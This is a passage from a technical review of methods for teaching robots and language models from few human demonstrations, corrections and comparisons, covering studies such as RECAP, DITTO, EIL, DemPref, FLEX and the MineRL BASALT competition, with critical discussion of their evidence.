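If the model had predicted 80 remaining steps at the end, the advantage would have been −30. RECAP compares each advantage with a threshold for the task and adds a note to the training data marking it as positive or negative. The policy learns from all the data, good and bad, and is given the positive note when it runs. Torne and colleagues use their scores in a similar way, but with several criteria instead of a single yes-or-no signal.

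Amin and colleagues always count human corrections as positive because they assume that experts correct well. But they doubt that corrections alone are enough, because taking over disrupts the task, operators vary in quality, and a person cannot easily improve fine details such as speed. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and the robot's own practice to improve the rest.

RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), the company's web account of the work, reports success above 90% and shows the robot making espresso drinks between 5:30 in the morning and 11:30 at night. The paper reports 13 hours of espresso making without a break. The robot also folded 50 items of laundry in a home it had not seen before and assembled 59 chocolate boxes in a working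 factory. These long runs test endurance better than 25 separate trials, but they include no comparison policy, and the company chose which ones to show.

These results depend on much more human data. Amin and colleagues trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots before any practice began. For each new task, RECAP starts with further demonstrations and then adds one success label per practice attempt. The labels take little effort and nobody has to compare videos, but most laboratories could not build the starting model.

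Torne and colleagues compared their method with their own version of RECAP's training signal. In simulated object-placing, their method succeeded on 84% of attempts and the RECAP version on 17%. They argue that success labels carry little information when almost every attempt fails, which is a fair point about weak starting policies. Their simulated version of RECAP used small networks trained from scratch, so the result does not show how the full RECAP method would perform with a strong pre-trained model that succeeds often from the start.

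Later models from the company may reduce the need for practice on each task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a single general model that performs as well as the company's fine-tuned specialists on a wide range of tasks. With such a model, human effort shifts from individual tasks to the shared training data. Pre-training data also mattered in commercial use of the earlier π0.6, which had learned its tasks by cloning alone. Physical Intelligence reports that, in a laundry application, including data from its partner Weave in pre-training halved the number of human interventions per load and reduced repeated missed grasps by 42%. When a robot seems to need few demonstrations, much of the reason may be that it has already been trained on thousands from similar tasks.

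### Few trials in few laboratories

More trials would not remove all the uncertainty in these results. Jiang and colleagues ran 25 trials of each policy, but trained it on a single set of five correction episodes. If the operator had an unusually good session, all 25 trials benefited. The same applies to one set of peeling demonstrations or one training run on shorts. Simulation studies can repeat the whole procedure several times and measure how much the results vary. Repeating it on a physical robot requires collecting the human data again, which these studies did not do.

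Each group also ran the comparisons between its own method and the rival methods. HG-DAgger performed worse than PHIL in one laboratory and worse than HIL-UMI in another. The two laboratories used different tasks, policies and operators, and in each case the better method belonged to the people running the comparison, who had good reason to tune it carefully. Jiang and colleagues removed one source of unfairness by sharing the same correction data between methods. Nobody has yet run PHIL, RECAP and the method of Torne and colleagues on a common task.

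Scoring raises a problem similar to the one with scripted teachers. The peeling study used the same rubric to train the reward model and to score the final peels. This is reasonable if the aim is to satisfy one expert, but no second person checked that the refined peels looked better. None of the 2026 papers describes hiding from the scorer which policy was running. That matters little when the scorer only checks whether a lemon is in the drawer, but more when the scorer judges how neat a fold is.

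*Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting completion time, recovery from failure, the number of physical interactions, human interventions and safety incidents alongside success. Few of the comparisons here include more than two of these measures. Counting interventions per hour would be especially useful for corrective methods, because it would show whether the person's workload falls as the robot learns.

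The teachers were also unusually well prepared. Lin and colleagues relied on one expert annotator, and Amin and colleagues on expert operators who could steer two arms through a 15-minute task. Jiang and colleagues needed operators to judge a path in three dimensions within 1.5 seconds. A customer teaching a robot at home would probably give worse demonstrations and correct the robot more slowly. The PHIL results with late corrections suggest that a method tuned for skilled operators could then do worse than simple cloning.

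## Experiments on language models

Unlike a robot, a language model can make another attempt in seconds, so its own attempts can supply most of the training data. DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization), a method by Shaikh and colleagues, relies on this to teach a model one person's writing style from fewer than ten of that person's texts.

### From seven texts to hundreds of comparisons

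Shaikh and colleagues started from Mistral 7B Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions. DITTO first fine-tunes it briefly on the person's texts by behaviour cloning, stopping before the model memorises them. The model then writes ten answers to each prompt that the person had answered, and the method assumes that the person's text is better than all ten. After ten training steps the updated model writes ten new answers to each prompt. The method assumes that these are better than the previous batch but still worse than the person's text. After $t$ rounds the full ranking is

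$$\text{person's texts} \succ Y_t \succ Y_{t-1} \succ \cdots \succ Y_0,$$

where $Y_0$ contains the answers from the briefly fine-tuned model and $Y_t$ those from the latest version. Each training batch draws three kinds of pair from it.

| Share of batch | Chosen text | Rejected text |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | The person's | The current model's |
| 20% | The person's | An earlier version's |
| 10% | A later version's | An earlier version's |

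DPO then trains the model on these pairs, using the briefly fine-tuned version as the fixed reference model in the loss.

With the published settings, DITTO trains for 40 steps of about 24 comparisons each. Seven human texts thus produce roughly 960 comparisons, involving 280 model-written answers. DITTO infers every comparison from the assumed ranking, much as D-REX assumes that noisier robot attempts are worse, so the demonstrations are the only human feedback.

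Behaviour cloning makes the person's phrases more likely. Training on the inferred comparisons also makes the model's stock phrases, such as "I hope this email finds you well", less likely. The assumption that each version of the model improves on the last is less well supported. In one test, two rounds of training gave a slightly lower win rate than one, but the assumption affects only a tenth of the pairs.

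### Twenty authors and an automatic judge

Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 20 authors. Ten were students who had written emails and essays on controversial subjects, and ten were journalists who had written news articles. Each author supplied seven training texts, and the test prompts differed from the training prompts. A student's training texts might include an essay on marijuana laws, while a test prompt asked about the Catholic Church.

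GPT-4 judged the results by comparing two generated texts with a real text by the author and picking the generated text that was more like the author's. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other six.

| Method | Emails and essays | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no examples | 27.3% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, seven examples in the prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9% | 19.4% |
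| GPT-4, seven examples in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |

DITTO's average win rate is 77.1%, but this depends on the methods it was compared with, and two of the six were easy to beat because they had no examples to imitate. The comparison with fine-tuning on the same texts is more informative. DITTO led by 15 points on emails and essays and by 9 on news. Putting the examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) worked much better with GPT-4 than with Mistral. On the emails and essays, DITTO's advantage over few-shot GPT-4 was not statistically significant, and few-shot GPT-4 came first for three of the ten students.

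Of the competing methods, SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) has the most similar design. It also treats the training examples as better than the model's own output, but it replaces the reference model after every round and does not compare the examples with output from earlier versions. SPIN was designed for thousands of examples, so its poor result with seven is weak evidence of how well it works as intended.

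GPT-4 was an imperfect judge. When Shaikh and colleagues asked it to tell an author's real text from another student's on the same subject, it was right 82% of the time. Language models also tend to favour their own writing, which would count against DITTO in comparisons with GPT-4. That bias was probably small, because GPT-4 preferred the author's real text to its own unprompted imitation 99% of the time. A larger limitation is that the test measures resemblance, and an email can have someone's quirks without being one they would want to send.

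### What sixteen people preferred

A user study tested people's preferences directly. Sixteen people, many of them doctoral students used to prompting language models, each chose four email-writing tasks. They wrote two demonstrations for each of two tasks, so each model learned from four texts. Participants could start from a GPT-4 draft and often rewrote nearly half of it.

For each of the other two tasks, each participant saw one email from each of five methods and compared them in pairs, without knowing which method had written each email. This gave 20 judgements per person and 320 in total, which were used only for testing.

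| Method | Comparisons won, out of 128 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 88 | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 71 | 55.5% |
| GPT-4, four examples in the prompt | 66 | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, participant's own instructions | 60 | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 35 | 27.3% |

DITTO's lead over every other method was statistically significant. This is the best evidence for the method, because the people who wrote the demonstrations also judged the results. But the 128 comparisons involving DITTO cover only 32 emails, all on tasks similar to the demonstrated ones. The participants' own instructions worked no better than their examples, even though they could revise the instructions repeatedly, which suggests that some preferences are easier to show than to describe.

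### What each example and each component added

On the students' emails and essays, the win rate was 5% higher in relative terms with two training texts than with one, 11.9% higher with three, and 15.4% higher with seven. An author whose model won 60% of comparisons after one text would therefore reach about 67% with three and 69% with seven. Most of the measured gain came from the second and third texts. The curve starts at one text, so it does not show how much the first contributed.

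The choice of demonstrations may also matter. Shaikh and colleagues asked a language model to rate how alike each author's demonstrations were. DITTO's advantage over few-shot prompting tended to be larger for authors whose demonstrations were more alike (a correlation of 0.42), but there were too few authors for this to be more than suggestive.

They also removed or changed parts of the method one at a time:

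| Version of DITTO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1% |
| No pairs of two model-written texts | 68.1% |
| No comparisons with earlier versions' answers | 63.6% |
| All model answers written before training | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated every round | 45.8% |

New answers from the current model account for 13 points, probably because old answers no longer contain the mistakes that the model still makes. The largest loss came from updating the reference model, as SPIN does. Without a fixed reference, each round can move the policy further from its starting point, and seven texts are too few to prevent this. Performance also fell after about six rounds of training.

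Training on one person's style also damaged other abilities. Shaikh and colleagues gave a standard set of programming problems to a model trained on one author's writing, and the share it solved on the first attempt fell from 31% to 13%. Some trained models replied that they had no idea how to write code. DITTO stores what it learns in a small add-on to the original weights, and switching off the add-on for programming requests restored the original score.

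### Examples against direct comparisons

An experiment with DITTO tested the claim that examples teach a personal style with far less data than comparisons do. One of the researchers wrote four short emails, then labelled 500 pairs of model-written emails. Training on 500 comparisons of the original model's output did no better than DITTO with the four emails. Comparisons helped when the pairs came from a model already fine-tuned on those emails, but 500 were still not enough to match DITTO.

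The first result is what the mathematics of preference training would suggest. Training on comparisons makes a model's existing outputs more or less likely, and the original Mistral almost never wrote anything like "be there or be a melted ice cream cone". The second result is less certain because it comes from one person with an unusually distinctive style. Each win rate is also based on 20 pairs, so the true rate behind a measured 50% could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

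The test also put comparisons at a disadvantage. The researcher labelled answers from a fixed model, whereas DITTO kept drawing new answers from the current one. An ablation of DITTO shows that this resampling is worth 13 points. Shaikh and colleagues did not test human comparisons collected in rounds. The experiment therefore supports starting with examples, but it does not show how much human judgements could add afterwards.

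Learning from only four or seven texts also relies on the model's earlier instruction training. On the version of Mistral without that training, Shaikh and colleagues found that few-shot prompting and fine-tuning won only 9.4% and 10.4% of comparisons against DITTO run on the instruction-trained version. They did not run DITTO on the version without instruction training. They suspect that a handful of examples cannot teach a model both to follow instructions and to write like a particular person.

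### Newer models with the examples in the prompt

*Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared DITTO, still on Mistral 7B, with prompted versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet on the same two collections. Hyundong Cho, who led the work, had also worked on DITTO. The paper also introduced TICL, which imitates DITTO's trial and error without changing any weights. The model writes an attempt at one of the person's texts, explains how the attempt differs in style from the real one, and adds the failed attempt and the explanation to its prompt.

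The last two columns show how often GPT-4o, the judge, rated a generated text closer to the author's style than a text the author had written. A rate of 50% would mean that GPT-4o could not distinguish the two.

| Method | Against DITTO, emails and essays | Against DITTO, news | Against the author, emails and essays | Against the author, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO on Mistral 7B | – | – | 25.0% | 10.0% |
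| GPT-4o, examples in the prompt | 42.5% | 76.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o with TICL | 53.0% | 82.5% | 31.0% | 28.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, examples in the prompt | 74.0% | 86.5% | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet with TICL | 79.5% | 91.5% | 54.5% | 57.0% |

Claude 3 Sonnet, given only the examples in its prompt, clearly beat DITTO on both collections. This weakens the original finding that prompting does much worse than DITTO. A person with seven texts and access to a strong model may gain little from training a weak one. However, Cho and colleagues chose the ten authors in each collection whom the judge could identify most reliably, which favours people with a consistent style.

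Gârbacea and Tan (2025), in *HyPerAlign*, also found an advantage for prompting. They had a language model write hypotheses about an author's style and personality, then gave these to the model doing the writing. In the comparison that comes closest to isolating the method, both sides used a Mistral 7B model, and the prompted version beat DITTO 67% of the time on each collection. But a much larger model had written the hypotheses, and the main judge used the same hypotheses as its criteria. The win rate may therefore partly reflect how well the text matched the hypotheses, whether or not it matched the author.

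None of these studies separates the effect of DITTO's training from the effect of its model's age. No rerun of DITTO on a model from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published, so it is unknown whether the training would still improve a model that imitates well from a prompt. Beating DITTO also does not mean that the problem is solved. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested imitation from a few writing samples and concluded that language models still struggle with the implicit style of everyday authors. The test gives the model a summary of the target text, so the model has to reproduce only the style and does not have to guess the content.

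### Training on examples and judgements together

DITTO leaves human comparisons out altogether. Ordinary training in stages uses them, but it fits the reward model to the comparisons alone. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, argue that this wastes information, because demonstrations also show what people want. Their method, AIHF (Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback), fits one reward model to both kinds of data by maximising

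$$w\,L_{\text{demo}}(\pi_\theta) + L_{\text{pref}}(r_\theta),$$

where $r_\theta$ is the reward model and $\pi_\theta$ the best policy for that reward model. The first term measures how likely the policy makes the demonstrations, the second how well the scores predict the comparisons, and $w$ sets their relative weight.

Training alternates between improving the policy with reinforcement learning on the current scores and updating the reward model. Each reward model update raises the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones and, at the same time, the scores of demonstrations relative to the policy's latest output. The second comparison follows the same logic as DITTO. Li and colleagues show that one variant of their objective closely resembles SPIN with ordinary preference comparisons added.

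Their analysis of a simple case shows how staged and joint training differ. Suppose a model chooses between two openings for a letter. Of 100 demonstrations, 90 use opening A, but only one of four comparisons favours A. Staged training multiplies the odds, 9 to 1 from the demonstrations and 1 to 3 from the comparisons, so the final policy uses A 75% of the time. Joint training with equal weights pools the counts to give 91 out of 104, so its policy uses A 87.5% of the time. With 40 comparisons in the same proportions, the staged result stays at 75%, while the joint result falls to 71%, because joint training takes account of the amount of each kind of evidence.

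Pooling makes sense when both kinds of data reflect the same preference and differ only through noise, but less sense when people want something the demonstrator did not do. In the example, the four comparisons might be the only evidence that readers dislike opening A, and the 100 demonstrations would outweigh them. The weight $w$ can correct for this, but whoever sets it has to know which source to trust.

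The experiments used far more than a few examples. With models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Li and colleagues used 10,000 demonstrations and, in two of the tests, 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons. The demonstrations were replies that an AI model had written and people had preferred. A separate reward model scored joint training higher than staged training. Joint training also scored higher on average across six benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model, 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons. The results support using both sources together when data are plentiful but uneven. With seven demonstrations and thousands of comparisons, equal weighting would give the demonstrations almost no influence.

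### Learning from a user's replies

People who use a chatbot already give feedback when they ask for a shorter answer or point out a mistake. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on those replies without asking anyone for examples or ratings. After the user responds, their method, SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), gives the same model the original request again, this time with the user's response attached as a hint. It then checks how the hint changes the probability of each fragment $y_i$ of the answer that the model originally gave:

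$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ the user's response and $y_{<i}$ the answer up to that point. Suppose a user asks for a bare yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of the first superfluous word from 20% to 5%, then $A_i$ is −1.4, and training makes that word less likely in similar conversations. If the user simply changes the subject, the probabilities barely move and the model learns almost nothing.

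This method gives a separate signal for every fragment of an answer, whereas a comparison gives one signal for the whole answer. It works only if the model can interpret the complaint and can already produce a better answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 real conversations. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 improved slightly on every benchmark they report in the main experiment, for example from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. A 4-billion-parameter version gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got slightly worse at difficult mathematics and coding requests. Fine-tuning the smaller model on the answers in those conversations cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9%, so the gains do not come from copying the answers.

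Adapting a model to one person takes much less data. With a simulated user who preferred concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, the adapted model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new ones. Another language model played the user from a written description of the preferences, and the same model judged the results. Like other scripted teachers, it always replies, and its replies and judgements come from one fixed description, while a real person may stop answering or want different things on different days. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that a user could gradually steer such a system towards unsafe behaviour.

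### A few questions when the answer is needed

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserAlign, a system that learns a user's preferences without training the language model. For a question such as what to cook tonight, UserAlign generates 20 varied answers and asks the user to compare pairs of them. Like DemPref, it uses the choices to learn weights on a set of features, which here are numbers that a pre-trained model computes from each answer. Each comparison pairs the answer that currently looks best with the one that could beat it by the widest margin under any weights not yet ruled out. The system can stop when that margin is small enough.

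UserAlign treats every choice as free of error to reduce the number of questions it asks. Each choice rules out some weights completely, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model it would only make them less likely. One careless answer can therefore exclude the user's real preferences, but Pădurean and colleagues argue that people are consistent enough during a short session on one question.

The experiment had 960 online participants, some playing an assigned character and others following their own taste. After ten comparisons about food, those following their own taste preferred the chosen answer to the model's default answer 85.8% of the time. An answer picked at random from the pool won 43.8% of the time, so the comparisons clearly helped. Selecting which pairs to compare, rather than using random pairs, mattered less. Ten comparisons of random pairs gave a win rate of 76.7%. For images,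 where the pool had 40 candidates, the win rate after 20 comparisons was 82.4% with selected pairs and 79.2% with random ones. Neither gap is clearly larger than chance would produce. Both gaps were wider when participants played a character, perhaps because people answer more consistently when they follow a short written description.

UserAlign takes little human effort for a single question. Its ten comparisons are about half the 19 that a simple knockout needs to find the best of 20 answers. But it does not carry over what it learned from one question to the next, so the effort per question does not fall with use.

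### Written profiles

Many assistants carry a user's preferences from one task to the next by summarising the user's history as text and including it in the prompt, but much of this profile is irrelevant to any one request. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) introduces AlignXada, a method that learns from examples what to keep. It starts with general instructions for rewriting a profile, applies them to 20 examples, each with a profile, a request and the wanted response, and scores the resulting answers. A language model then revises the instructions based on the failures. After five rounds, the method keeps the version that did best on a separate set of examples.

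The 20 examples come from several users, none of whom appear in the final test. The system learns from them which parts of a profile matter for a kind of task, such as writing professional emails, and gets the information about the individual from the profile. Across 13 tasks and three models, the rewritten profiles raised scores by an average of 3.82 points and were less than a quarter of the original length. The average gain was 7 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but only about 2 for Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini.

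In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, the results depended on the number of examples used in each round. Using 20 improved 11 of the 13 tasks, using 10 improved seven, and using five improved four but slightly lowered the average score. With so few examples, the revised instructions probably fit quirks of the sample. The figure of 20 does not count the second set of examples or each user's history, which a large model had to read to write the profile.

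Liu and colleagues also found that the original profiles supported 97.5% of the claims in the rewritten ones, so the rewriting invented little. But on the conversational tasks, the original profiles contained only 34% of the preferences that the test questions depended on, and no set of examples could teach the system to recover the rest.

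## Studies of people as teachers

People hesitate, press the wrong key and sometimes demonstrate behaviour they would not choose, whereas a scripted teacher responds immediately and is designed only to raise the score. Only studies with people can show how much time and effort teaching takes them and how far a learner can rely on what they do.

### One demonstration and fifteen questions

Palan and colleagues tested DemPref with 15 people and a Fetch robot with a seven-jointed arm. Participants had to teach the arm to reach a target while avoiding a block and staying close to the table. They steered it from a keyboard, and none had used the system before. Each person gave five demonstrations for a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, and gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons for DemPref. The researchers then trained a policy in simulation on each learned score, and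 participants watched each policy run three times on the physical arm in a rearranged scene.

Participants judged that the robot taught with DemPref did the task better and preferred DemPref for future use. If people had no real preference, chance would produce margins this large about 2% of the time. These results are ratings, and the study reports no measured distances to the target.

The researchers had chosen the amounts of data so that a simulated user would teach about equally well with either method. Real people did better with DemPref, probably because their demonstrations were worse than a planning program's. Many struggled with the keyboard, and one said they were not "kinetically gifted". In one test scene, the block stood closer to the robot than it had during teaching, and the arm taught by demonstrations alone sometimes did not try to reach the target. Its learned score put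 so much weight on avoiding the block that moving toward the target lowered the total.

Participants did not rate DemPref as significantly easier to use, despite their trouble with the keyboard. The computer took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or about 11 minutes for 15 questions, and several people complained about the wait. Another participant found it hard to tell what difference the two attempts were meant to show.

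A better rule for choosing questions might fix that second complaint, though a faster computer would not. In a later study, Bıyık and colleagues asked 15 people about two simulated tasks and 12 people about the Fetch arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task in random order, half chosen by DemPref's original rule and half by a newer rule that maximises the expected gain in information. People rated the newer rule's questions as easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also saw significantly fewer pairs that they could not tell apart. To encourage consistent answers, the researchers had asked everyone to rank the features in plain language beforehand. People who teach without that preparation might be less consistent.

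### Driving one way and wanting another

A skilled demonstration can mislead a learner if the demonstrator wants it to behave differently from what they showed. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile route themselves. In a later session they rode in four automated cars: an aggressive one, a defensive one, one that copied another student's driving and one that copied their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that nobody would recognise their own drive.

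On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a style different from their own on at least one of the four driving tasks. The statistical test treated about 60 choices from 15 people as independent, so the result is somewhat less certain than it looks. The preference for defensive driving was clear on two of the tasks, but on a third, where a slow car forced a lane change, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving.

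The students wanted a car that drove like them, but they were poor judges of how they drove. On each task, 80–93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, while 46–67% failed to identify their own style correctly. One passenger said of a car copying their own lane change that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably". Asking passengers to compare two rides avoids this problem, because they only have to judge the experience they care about.

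Later results only partly agree. Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let 14 people adjust an automated car in a simulator. The adjusted car drove more slowly and smoothly than the participants themselves had, kept larger gaps and stayed closer to the middle of the lane. The participants could not adjust lane position, so that difference probably came from the controller rather than from a preference.

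In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023), 42 Mercedes-Benz employees drove half of a German motorway route normally and half as they would like an automated car to drive. On a scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), their driving averaged 0.38 in the normal half and 0.36 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Either they wanted a car that drove as they did, or they could not show what they wanted by driving.

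The same people then rode in a car that drove very defensively. Those who drove similarly rated its comfort at 2.26 on a scale from −3 to 3, against 1.83 for those who drove less defensively. This suggests that a car can be too cautious for some passengers. But nobody rode in a car that copied their own driving, so the comparison is between different people in the same car. *Should my automated car drive as I do?* (Delmas, Camps and Lemercier, 2023) interprets the earlier research as converging on the benefits of copying the driver's style. The finding of Basu and colleagues is therefore not settled, but it does show that a demonstrator's actions and wishes can differ, which a learner cannot detect from the demonstrations alone.

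The motorway study also shows a weakness of ratings. Passengers rated 2,544 moments, about 60 each, and gave the highest possible score to 55% of them for comfort and 68% for safety. Scores that rarely vary give a learner little information. In a preliminary test, people had needed up to a minute to judge a single moment. According to Vasile and colleagues, an earlier study gave passengers a trigger to squeeze in proportion to their discomfort, and most squeezed it either fully or not at all.

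### When doing nothing counts as feedback

A person who supervises a robot gives it information even without touching the controls. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea in Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). HG-DAgger, described earlier, trains only on the stretches where the person steers, while EIL also learns from those where the person lets the robot carry on.

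The learner estimates a value for each action in each situation, and the record of who was in control constrains those values. The robot's actions must have values above a "good enough" threshold while the person leaves it alone, and below that threshold just before a takeover. During the takeover, the person's action must have a higher value than the alternatives. If an expert takes over as a rally car slides towards the edge of the track, the car learns how to recover and that the middle of the track is a better place to be.

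In simulated and real driving tests with a human expert, the method learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute. That minute excludes the time the expert spent watching the learner drive. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that letting people choose when to step in reduces the strain of staying alert but does not remove it. They consider DAgger's labelling worse because the person has to specify actions without controlling the car, and so tends to respond late and then overcorrect. The method needs so little expert control partly because the learner only has to drive well enough that nobody intervenes.

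EIL relies on people taking over at the right moment. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices stepped in early, while more experienced operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. Experts were also more consistent and guided the robot away from places where it was likely to fail, while the others often sent it on detours. Under EIL's rules, a novice who stepped in early would mark acceptable driving as bad, and an expert who waited would mark the approach to an obstacle as good enough.

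Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) address this in *MILE* by fitting a model of how people decide to intervene, and report learning from a handful of interventions. Their tests included a physical robot arm and a study with people. Simulations often avoid the problem. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), a trained driving program stands in for the expert and takes over whenever the probability that it would have chosen the learner's action is below 5%. A fixed rule like this doesn't hesitate as a real supervisor does, so it is a weak test of how well a method works with human supervisors.

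### Corrections in words

Methods such as DemPref can only weigh features that somebody listed beforehand, but a person can name a missing feature in a sentence. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), by researchers at MIT and New York University, introduces FLEX, which uses typed corrections to edit the list of features. Suppose a robot is carrying coffee and the user types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model adds the distance to the laptop as a feature, widens it to cover all electronic devices, and deletes an irrelevant feature such as the distance to a bowl. Demonstrations then determine how much each remaining feature matters.

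Twelve people from a university pool, five of them new to robots, tried FLEX and two other methods on a simulated robot arm. One of the other methods only adds features, and the second starts from a long list of features and only removes them. Each person gave five corrections per method during a one-hour session. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both other methods for understanding what they meant. They also rated its task performance higher than that of the method that only adds features. The differences in ease of use were not significant.

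The screen showed participants the intended movement beside the robot's current one, so they did not have to decide what they wanted. The study therefore tests whether people can put a given preference into words. In a separate test, the researchers combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical arm, and FLEX learned the intended score by the end of each five-correction sequence. FLEX uses words only to decide which features matter, so "stay even further away" does not change the weight it gives to distance. Its language model also relies on common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for unusual personal ones, where a user has the most to teach.

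One stage of the experiment shows a problem with any method that relies on people approving what they see. A phone lies against the laptop, so a robot that keeps its coffee away from the laptop also keeps it away from the phone. The user therefore approves, although the robot has no feature for phones. EIL would have counted this run as good enough for the same reason. Once someone removes the laptop, nothing keeps the coffee away from the phone.

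Another recent approach spares people the work of giving deliberate answers. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a simulated arm learned from error-related potentials, brain signals that appear when a person notices a mistake. The researchers tested the method with 12 people on a task where the arm had to keep a comfortable distance from household objects. People have to wear sensors, however, and the signal doesn't indicate what went wrong.

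### An open trial in Minecraft

In most of these studies, the researchers who designed a method also tested it. The MineRL BASALT competition let outside teams choose their own methods for four tasks in the video game Minecraft: finding a cave, making a scenic waterfall, penning animals and building a village house. The tasks had no programmed score. The organisers supplied human demonstrations, and paid judges watched pairs of videos and chose the better attempt. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that ranking the entries took thousands of these comparisons.

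About 300 people registered, but only ten teams submitted entries for all four tasks. The table shows the three winners and the organisers' behaviour-cloning baseline. Zero is the average score on a task, and higher is better.

| Task | KAIROS | Obsidian | NotYourRL | Cloning baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
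| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS combined learned and hand-built parts. Its team trained an image classifier on about 82,000 human-labelled pictures and used behavioural cloning to train a navigation policy on the demonstrations. A hand-written program switched between navigation and scripted actions for behaviour the team could not get the system to learn from the data. Obsidian learned only from the supplied demonstrations, using a form of inverse reinforcement learning and a network with memory of earlier frames. That memory helped the agent stay near a finished waterfall.

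KAIROS came first, but its individual scores make its hand-built parts look less effective than that ranking does. Its lead came entirely from the waterfall task. On the other three tasks it averaged −0.05, compared with 0.74 for Obsidian and 0.69 for NotYourRL, and its cave score was almost the same as the baseline's. The judges' comparisons were also too uncertain to separate the three overall averages. Scripting clearly helped on one task, but the competition does not show that it beats learning in general.

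NotYourRL built on the method of Ibarz and colleagues, starting with imitation and then training a reward model. The team ran out of time to collect human comparisons, so it labelled pairs of clips by rule, ranking human play above the agent's, the agent's above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, and the team submitted the imitation policy alone. A model can get many of these labels right by recognising human play, without learning what makes a good animal pen. High accuracy on comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will improve a policy.

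The organisers set up the competition to promote learning from human feedback, but none of the three winning entries used human comparisons of attempts. This shows that such comparisons were hard to use in the time available, but not how well they would have worked. All the winners performed far below human level. Shah and colleagues report that even the best entries found caves much less reliably than people do, and that no team made much progress on the house-building task.

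*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes the 2022 competition, which kept the human judges but focused on fine-tuning large pre-trained models with human feedback. In principle, if a model can already walk and dig, more of the human data can be used to teach it the task itself.

### What the time figures cover

The studies measure human time in different ways, and each figure leaves out part of the work.

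| Study | What one person gave | Time | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palan and colleagues | 1 demonstration and 15 comparisons | About 30 minutes | Choosing the features |
| Basu and colleagues | 1 drive covering 14 manoeuvres | 15–20 minutes | 5–10 minutes of practice |
| Spencer and colleagues | Takeovers while driving | About 1 minute | Watching the car |
| FLEX | 15 typed corrections for three methods | Within a one-hour session | Recording demonstrations |
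| Vasile and colleagues | 1 spoken rating | Up to 1 minute | The ride |

The time people spend on each comparison depends heavily on how the system chooses and presents it. The judges of the simulated backflip answered 900 comparisons in under an hour, or less than four seconds each, while DemPref's users waited 45 seconds to see a question. Annotators in the study of freeform preferences made judgements nearly twice as fast when they answered several questions about the same pair of videos.

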